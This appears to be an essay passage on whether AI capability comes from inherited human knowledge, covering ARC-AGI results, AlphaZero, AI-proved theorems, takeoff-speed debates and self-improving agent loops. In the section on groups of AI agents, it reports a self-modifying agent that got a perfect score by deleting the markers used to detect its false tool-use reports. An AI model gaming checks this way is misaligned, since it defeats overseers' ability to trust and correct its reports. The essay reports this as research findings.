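The last step is cultural inheritance in a plain sense, because people devised the method and passed it on. It raised the score far more than memory did. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the researchers reran any game on which the model scored below 80, using more effort, and kept the better result. The games were also public, so the harness's designers could have studied them.

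Chollet draws the line in a similar place. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings that any customer can use, such as keeping the model's earlier reasoning, but not a harness designed for the test. The line can be hard to draw in practice. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code. It scored 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard, using a model that anyone can download. Human scientists also keep records of rejected guesses, and such a file would help with almost any unfamiliar problem.

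### Astra's shorthand

ARC Prize found that Astra also described the games' rules in logical form and devised its own compact shorthand for recording the state of a game and planning its moves. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

Astra took the idea that symbols can stand for the state of a game from its training text, which included thousands of notations, such as those for chess moves, chemistry and knitting patterns. The Nicaraguan homesigners, who never invented a notation for numbers, had not learned a notation of any kind. Astra did work out for itself which features of an unfamiliar game needed a symbol, and its shorthand would have been useless if it had chosen the wrong ones. Chess players do much the same when they make up abbreviations for a new variant.

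### Practice on similar puzzles

Chollet's formula counts practice against a system, and nobody outside the companies knows how much practice their models have had. A developer can ask a model to write new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers by computer, and then train on the successful reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that this could produce millions of puzzles, so that most of those on the real test would resemble something in training. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions of the test, intentionally or not. As evidence, it cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 on one puzzle. The model was given a grid of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours, yet it called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code.

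*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, an account of a small home-made system, argues that language models have learned to solve ARC puzzles rather than to reason. General reasoning should have carried over to ARC-AGI-2, but when it appeared, models that had done well on the first version did badly again.

This objection is weaker for ARC-AGI-3, where the scored games are hidden and differ more from one another. It also can't explain why Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 when only the harness changed. It could still explain part of the difference between Sol and Astra, since OpenAI had several months after the test's release to train on similar games. The same problem arose with the chimpanzee Ayumu, who had practised his memory task far more than the students he beat. With ARC-AGI-3, though, the humans had practised too, since most people who take such a test will have played computer games and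 know without instructions that a level has a goal.

The foundation also concludes from the earlier tests that AI models reason well only where they have a lot of knowledge, whereas human reasoning is not bound by knowledge in this way. The first claim is consistent with OpenAI's report that the model that scored 7.8 per cent on simple games had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open since the 1970s. The conjecture states that in any network where no single link holds two parts together, some collection of loops uses every link exactly twice. However, part of the contrast between the two results was due to the harness, and Astra's results two months later weaken the claim. The second claim is too strong. Franklin's men could reason, but this helped them little because they did not know how seals breathe. People may need less knowledge than models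 do to begin reasoning about a new subject, but that is a difference of degree.

### Systems that learn without human text

A system can learn to solve new problems without any human text. The best-known example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It began with random moves and improved by playing against itself. After about nine hours of training in chess, it won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs.

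Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported in 2022 that AlphaZero's network had learned to represent some concepts that chess players use, such as threats to the king. It also had ideas that players lacked. In 2025 Lisa Schut and colleagues reported that four grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying positions that illustrated some of these ideas. Playing well therefore did not require centuries of accumulated chess knowledge.

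By Chollet's definition, though, AlphaZero was not very intelligent, because it played about 44 million games of chess in training. A grandmaster who played ten games a day for forty years would play 146,000, about 1/300 as many. Chess also has fixed rules and a definite winner, so a computer can play millions of games and learn from each. Nobody could learn to hunt seals that way, because they would starve before they had made enough attempts. Part of what people inherit is the results of earlier trials, which they don't have to repeat.

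Small systems can solve some ARC puzzles without training on text. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a system that uses the same type of network as a language model but was trained on only about a thousand puzzles. After an hour and a half of training on one graphics card, it solved 44 per cent of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7 per cent of an ARC-AGI-2 set. When its designer trained it on each puzzle separately, so that it couldn't learn from the others, its score on the first set fell to 20 per cent. More than half of its success therefore depended on a stock of earlier, human-written puzzles. Larger systems of this kind have since done better on ARC-AGI-2, the harder version. Faisal mentions one, also trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

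Case and Danger's program, AlexNot, looks for the shortest set of instructions that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It uses no neural network. In the invented puzzle, "fill closed outlines" is much shorter than a list of every cell that changed, and a short rule that fits all the examples is more likely than a long one to work on the next grid. AlexNot starts with simple sets of instructions, keeps the short ones that make few errors, changes them at random, and repeats. It solved 13.33 per cent of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of computing per puzzle.

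People built knowledge into both AlexNot and the small network, though neither read any text. Case and Danger wrote AlexNot's detectors for features such as shapes and symmetry. The small network's designer gave it each cell's position in the grid, and so which cells were next to each other. Removing this information cut its score from 44 to 24 per cent. So a system can solve some new puzzles without any text, but nobody has yet built one that solves many of them without building in some of what people know about grids.

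What a system learns also depends on whether it imitates someone or pursues a goal. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small network on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. The training data contained only starting positions and a "teacher" program's moves. The network then solved 99.9 per cent of new scrambled boards, nearly always with exactly the teacher's moves. There are over ten trillion possible boards, so it can't have memorised them.

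Bhatia then gave the network a board one move from finished, which a six-year-old could solve, and it failed. It also failed on a finished board, where it only had to stop. The network had trained on randomly scrambled boards, which almost never start close to the solution, so it had seen no examples like these. It had learned the teacher's method but not its purpose. AlphaZero could not have failed in quite this way, because its training rewarded winning rather than imitating a teacher. Language models now have both kinds of training, which may be why they can solve new problems but still make mistakes that no person would.

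### Models trained on old text

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a more ambitious test. Developers would train a model only on text from before 1911, to give it the written knowledge Einstein had, and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

Several groups have trained models on old text, though mostly for other purposes. Researchers in Zurich announced a family of these models in December 2025 for historians to question. The training text for the earliest one ends in 1913, before the First World War. In April 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford introduced Talkie, trained on English text from before 1931. They tested whether it could write computer programs, which did not exist then. After seeing some examples, Talkie could write a few very simple ones. In one case, it received a program that encoded a message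 by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and it produced the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus.

This was a tiny step, but the training text can't have contained it. Talkie did much worse at programming than a similar model trained on modern text, as we would expect if most programming skill is inherited.

Such tests have two weaknesses. Later text tends to get into the training data through reprints with modern introductions and misdated documents. An early version of Talkie, for example, contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. There is also much less old text to train on. Talkie trained on about 260 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what Qwen3 received. If a model like this failed to arrive at relativity, it might be because it was too weak to handle the physics of 1911, not because text can't lead to new ideas.

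### New theorems

Unsolved mathematical problems avoid the first weakness, since no text contains their solutions. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which djbinder posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, covers the 100 open problems that papers mention most often. Of these, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which was more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

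djbinder found that among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This gives no support to the suspicion that AI systems mainly find counterexamples, which a computer can do by trying a huge number of cases.

A November 2026 result about two calculations on a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent, shows why searching through cases is not enough. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. With 20 rows and columns, each formula has about 2.4 quintillion terms, but the minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand multiplications. Mathematicians had suspected since the late 1970s that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, a conjecture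 known as VP ≠ VNP.

On 23 November Anthropic released a proof written by AI, and OpenAI followed with another. The proofs show that as a table of numbers grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute its permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. To prove this, the models had to rule out every shortcut, including ones nobody has thought of. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

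A theorem can be important without its proof being original. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from the last, but it can't check whether the main idea is new. In late 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao described the open problems that AI tools were then solving as the lowest-hanging fruit, meaning problems with simple proofs by fairly standard methods. That description no longer fits, because generations of specialists had tried the standard methods on problems like VP ≠ VNP.

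Even so, the solutions may combine known methods in ways nobody had tried. ARC Prize's organisers take a similar view. According to Faisal, they think AI can now work exhaustively through open problems that people have stated formally, and they are designing ARC-AGI-4 to test what they call the invention gap, the creation of new ideas rather than the use of known ones. But human mathematicians also build nearly everything from earlier results, so if recombination counts as invention for people, it should count for models too.

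People also contributed directly to some of the results. The mathematician Levent Alpöge produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis together with Claude. In every case, people had already chosen the problem and stated it precisely, and that work is also part of the inheritance. Mathematicians took a long time to see that the permanent was worth asking about.

### Research without an answer key

Models do less well on tasks whose answers a computer cannot check. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, for which it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of that standard, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on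 their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

Some of the shortfall may come from missing knowledge rather than poor reasoning. Epoch's staff have a sense of what their readers find interesting, but they have probably never written it down in full. The models did better at analysing a data centre, a task with a more definite answer. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on it.

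The models also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious handicap for anything that has to improve by selection. In the sorting experiment, the better method usually took over only where people could see their teachers' scores. In mathematics, a proof checker gives a model something like those scores. In open-ended research, the model has to judge for itself which idea is best, and if it favours its own first attempt, more attempts will not help it much.

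## What the answer implies for the speed of AI progress

Forecasts of how fast AI will advance often draw on the gap between humans and other apes. If a modest change in brains made our ancestors vastly more powerful, a modest improvement in AI might do the same for machines. The precedent is much less clear if that power came from knowledge passed down through culture, because language models are already trained on much of what people have written down.

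### From ape brains to AI

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that human brains have only about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, after some five million years of evolution. Evolution also improved the brain's design in that time. He concludes that large gains in thinking don't require exponentially more hardware, contrary to what some sceptics of rapid AI progress had claimed.

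Yudkowsky next argues from the energy brains use, which in humans is about 20 per cent of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with 19 per cent, and extra thinking brought no further benefit, evolution would shrink the brain and use the saved energy elsewhere, such as in the immune system. But our ancestors' brains grew, so extra thinking must have remained worth the energy it used, and better brain design must have made it more worthwhile. He sees no reason why the benefits of greater intelligence should stop just above the human level.

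The argument is good evidence that bigger brains were useful, but it doesn't show what they were useful for. According to the cultural brain hypothesis, they were useful because there was more and more to learn from other people. An AI system that has already read most of what people know might not gain nearly as much from extra capacity. Yudkowsky also accepts that brain growth seems to have stopped being advantageous in recent evolutionary history, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours.

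### A threshold that humans crossed once

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope attributes the jump in human abilities to culture. Without culture, an animal passes on its genes but little of what it learned. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one per generation. If people passed on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, knowledge would build up about 100,000 times faster than through evolution. A slight improvement in passing things on could therefore have preserved a huge amount of learning that was previously lost.

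Pope argues that AI development has no comparable waste to eliminate. Developers already spend most of their computing power on training one large model, which takes in human knowledge from the start. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, similarly calls the difference between chimpanzees and modern humans a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated.

Pope's figures are guesses, and the chimpanzees who learned to work the peanut box show that he underestimates how much animals pass on. He may also underestimate the waste in AI, which is a little like the loss when an animal dies without teaching anyone. A model that works out a clever solution in one conversation usually starts the next without it, unless its harness saves notes or its developers later train on the transcript.

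Yudkowsky had already considered the idea of a threshold that can be crossed only once. He accepts that humans crossed one when they began to share knowledge, but doubts that they are close to sharing it fully, because people can't hand over a complete skill or make a thousand copies of Einstein. He then gives the sceptic a reply, which a simplified version of his example illustrates. Suppose a society's output is its population multiplied by the share of knowledge that each member passes on. A hundred million people who pass on 1 per cent would have an output of 1 million, while a thousand AI systems that pass on everything would have an output of only 1,000. But the AI systems could catch up by increasing their number to a million, which they could do by adding computers, without waiting generations.

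History also gives some reason to doubt that the gains from sharing knowledge are over. Yudkowsky asks why such rapid progress followed the printing press if speech and writing had already brought most of the benefit.

### What evolution was selecting for

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI progress would be gradual, reviving some older arguments by the economist Robin Hanson, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano explains the human jump by arguing that evolution selected for leaving more offspring rather than for producing technology, and a chimpanzee gains little from being slightly better at passing on ideas. AI developers, by contrast, want useful AI, so he expects progress in usefulness "is much more likely to be linear", in a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He expects developers to find each useful ability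 early, in a weak form, and improve it step by step.

Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, defends this argument with an example in the comments on the same post. A physicist who has studied for years needs abstract algebra for a problem in relativity, and she learns it quickly because of the mathematics she already knows. On a graph, her knowledge of algebra would jump suddenly while her knowledge of physics rose steadily. Shah compares culture to the algebra and leaving offspring to the physics.

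Richard Ngo is less sure in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He thinks the value of culture may rise abruptly whatever evolution selects for, because small gains in copying accuracy have large effects. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill reaches an average of 10 people, including its inventor, before it is lost. At 95 per cent it reaches 20, and at 99 per cent, 100. A commenter objected that catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house, so people would become able to copy different skills reliably at different times, and culture as a whole could still grow smoothly.

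Ngo gave a 40 per cent chance that this kind of abrupt rise in usefulness is the main reason other animals lack human-like culture. He gave 45 per cent to Christiano's explanation and 15 per cent to the possibility that cultural skills are too complicated to evolve easily. These are rough personal estimates, but they show that the history of apes does little to settle which explanation is right.

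He also doubts that developers always look in the right direction. If they overlook a simple but powerful change for years, progress could jump when somebody finally tries it. In a small recent example, a change of harness nearly tripled an OpenAI model's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. But this change took months rather than millennia to find, and the task was narrow.

AI need not follow the human path, whichever account of that path is right, and this weakens the whole comparison. If individual brainpower made the difference, evolution still had to feed the brain and fit it through the birth canal, and developers face neither limit. On the cultural account, Shah noted that individuals in one model of cultural evolution need to learn from others because their brains can only be so large and because they die. An AI system can grow at a roughly proportional cost and need not die, so he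 thought that, by that model's logic, it would do better to learn things for itself. In practice, Shah still expects AI systems to learn from people to use the knowledge people already have.

Even if we knew what happened to our ancestors, we therefore couldn't be sure how fast AI will advance. It would help more to know whether an AI system can produce new knowledge quickly now that it has human knowledge.

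### Two forecasts from the same theory

People who credit human success to culture disagree sharply about what that implies for AI progress. The philosopher Neil Levy (2016), in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, uses the deaths of Franklin's men and of Burke and Wills to argue that intelligence achieves little by itself. He thinks we fear very clever machines partly because we wrongly credit our own success to cleverness.

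Levy considers a machine that is cleverer than us and has also read our books. He thinks it would outdo us if the world stood still. But the world keeps changing, so old solutions stop working. To keep finding new ones, the machine would need the process that produced the old ones, in which many people try things, criticise one another and pass on what works. His example is two scientists with rival theories. Each is biased towards his own but looks hard for flaws in the other's, so the pair can get nearer the truth than either would alone.

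Levy overstates his case when he says that human problem-solving is not very much more impressive than a gorilla's. Four-year-old children already do far better than apes on both physical and social tasks. He also sees nothing to stop AI systems from building up their own culture, and accepts that they might improve it faster than people can, so his argument applies mainly to a single system working alone.

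*Limits to Learning* makes a similar case about data. AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, surpassed centuries of human progress in Go within days because it could play as many games against itself as needed. Most of the world can't be simulated so easily. The essay illustrates this with a choice between having every research paper from the next fifty years and having an IQ of 200. The papers are attractive because they contain the results of experiments, which even a very clever person could not get by thinking.

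How much the need for experiments slows AI depends on the subject. Yudkowsky observes that physicists run particle accelerators around the clock, so faster thinking would mostly leave them waiting for the machine. Many other laboratories close at night so their staff can sleep, which suggests that thinking is scarcer than equipment there. Mathematics hardly needs experiments, so the recent AI proofs fit this pattern but are a poor guide to how fast AI could advance in medicine.

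The opposite forecast also starts from culture. In *Why Humans Survived and Smarter Species Didn't* (2025), an interview with Joseph Henrich, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI systems could be far better than people at everything the collective brain depends on. He suggested that we would look like the isolated Tasmanians by comparison. A person takes decades to train, but a trained model can be copied in full, and a million copies can share what they find and need not retire or forget. A company that works unusually well, such as the early SpaceX, is hard to imitate because nobody knows exactly what made it work. If its staff were AI systems, someone could copy all of them and run a thousand such companies on different problems.

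Henrich agreed that AI has great potential to expand the collective brain, but he had several worries. Many inventions began as copying mistakes, which perfect copying would remove. Chance meetings matter too. He cited a Silicon Valley study, based on phone locations, in which companies were more likely to cite each other's patents when their employees went to the same coffee shops. Wars, epidemics and bad harvests also force human societies to try new things, and a population of similar AI systems might have too few such shocks. He also wondered what would happen when developers run out of training data.

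Henrich also thought that copying a successful organisation exactly could fail, because what works now may not work in ten years. Keeping many different versions would help. His own interest is in using AI to help groups of people solve problems, since people have things they care about and want to invent. He added, "I don't have strong opinions about any of this."

His worry about sameness seems more serious than his worry about mistakes. Software can easily add random variation, and language models already make plenty of mistakes, but independent judgement is harder to supply. In Epoch AI's tests, models preferred their own output to better work by people. A thousand copies with the same preference would be poor at the mutual criticism that Levy describes.

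### The knowledge production loop

An AI system can add to the knowledge it inherited if it is trained on its own findings or keeps them as notes. The 2025 proposal that defined crystallised and fluid intelligence by computation calls this the knowledge production loop. In AlphaGo, a simple example, the network first learned from a database of games by strong players. With search added, the system found better moves than the network alone, and its developers trained the network on the games it played with search. The improved network made the next search better, and so on.

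Notes can complete the loop without any new training. In 2025 Mirac Suzgun and colleagues gave models a file in which to save useful methods from one problem to the next. One of the tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers to make 24. For example, 4, 7, 8 and 8 can be combined as (7 − 8/8) × 4. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 10 to 99 per cent after it came up with a short program to try the combinations and saved it. The improvement came from reusing one good method, much as people do with long multiplication, rather than from better reasoning about numbers.

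The loop can also improve AI development. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to computer programs, tests them, and builds on the best. Its changes sped up one calculation in Gemini's training by 23 per cent, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent.

Whether such gains lead to an explosion depends on how much further improvement each one brings. If each gain leads to another that is smaller by a fixed proportion, the total is limited, as in Dickens and Flynn's model of rising IQ. If each leads to one at least as large, progress continues until computing power, data or good ideas run short. Yudkowsky compares this threshold to the critical size a pile of uranium bricks must reach before it can sustain a chain reaction. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much further improvement each gain brings in AI research.

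Training models on other models' output without selecting the best of it can make them worse. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on real text, then trained each later model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a passage about old buildings had turned into a list of jackrabbits of different colours. Nobody was choosing the best copies, and errors built up as they do when people teach each other to tie knots. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that models avoided this collapse if developers added the new output to the original text instead of replacing it. Running out of human text may therefore matter less than Henrich feared, at least where a computer can check which new results are worth keeping.

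### Whether groups of AI agents accumulate skill

The best test would be a transmission chain of AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Jenny Zhang and colleagues ran something close to this in 2025 with the Darwin Gödel Machine. It started with a simple harness for a programming model. In each round, the system picked an earlier version of the harness, had it rewrite its own code, and tested the result on real software faults. It kept every working version in an archive, so later versions could branch from any of them.

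After 80 rounds, the best version could fix 50 per cent of the faults, up from 20 per cent at the start. The language model never changed, so the whole gain came from better tools and procedures, such as making several attempts and choosing the best, and keeping a record of earlier failures. When the researchers removed the archive of earlier versions, so that each new version could build only on the latest one, the system improved much less. This supports Henrich's point about keeping many variants. But human programmers already use most of the new procedures, and the model may have known of them from its training text.

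Selection can also reward the wrong thing. In a separate test, the researchers wanted the system to stop falsely reporting that it had used tools. One version got a perfect score by deleting the markers the researchers used to detect false reports.

In an earlier experiment, reported in 2024, Jonathan Cook and colleagues trained small networks by reinforcement learning on tasks such as visiting goals in the right order. Networks trained in generations, each able to observe the one before and also explore for itself, outperformed networks that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. This is the reverse of the result with students in Wisconsin, where people working alone for four sessions easily beat chains of four. The difference may be that a network trained for a long time tends to settle into one method, while a new one is still flexible. These networks had no language, though,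 and the tasks were very simple.

In another 2024 experiment, Eleni Nisioti and colleagues had groups of language models play a game in which players combine basic elements, such as water and earth, to make new ones. Groups whose members changed whom they shared with did better than groups in which everyone shared with everyone. Derex and Boyd reported a similar result for people in 2016, with partly connected groups doing better than fully connected ones.

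Accumulation also depends on the model. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested this in December 2024 with groups of 12 agents that could give each other resources. The recipient got twice what the giver gave, so everyone gained if everyone was generous. After each generation the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before choosing their own. Over ten generations, agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous and much richer, while agents that used GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash did not. Even with Claude, the outcome varied between runs.

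Together, these experiments show that AI agents can accumulate methods when there is a clear score for identifying the good ones. They all used models that are now well out of date, so their failures are weak evidence about current systems. None of the experiments shows agents building up knowledge over many generations on problems where good work is hard to recognise.

A large group does not always outperform one person, either. Yudkowsky describes a 1999 chess match between Garry Kasparov, then world champion, and more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the Internet. With advice from several strong young players, the crowd played far better than its best member could have alone. Kasparov still won, after four months and 62 moves.

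### The pace of AI research in 2026

If the loop were already running fast, AI companies should be improving their models faster as AI takes over more of the work. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon was above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

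AI can write most of the code for a research project without speeding up the research very much. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 40 spent writing code and 60 spent choosing what to try, running experiments and interpreting them. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 64 days, so research moves only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time at all, the project would still take 60 days.

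A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, sounded more optimistic. In an interview published on 29 November and reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements can be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI might be doing a growing share of the work while overall progress continues at its old pace. The situation may also have changed during the autumn.

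People can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025 the evaluation group METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. Current tools are far better, so the 19 per cent slowdown is no longer a good guide to their effect. But the programmers' misjudgment is a reason to give measurements like Google DeepMind's index more weight than general impressions.

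Even if AI research sped up greatly, the rest of society would not change at the same rate. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended tasks.

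Henrich told Patel that some of the most important human innovations were institutions and other ways to get people to cooperate. Societies worked out which of these were useful by living with them for generations. A model can read about every court that people have described, but people would have to run a new kind of court to learn whether it is fair.
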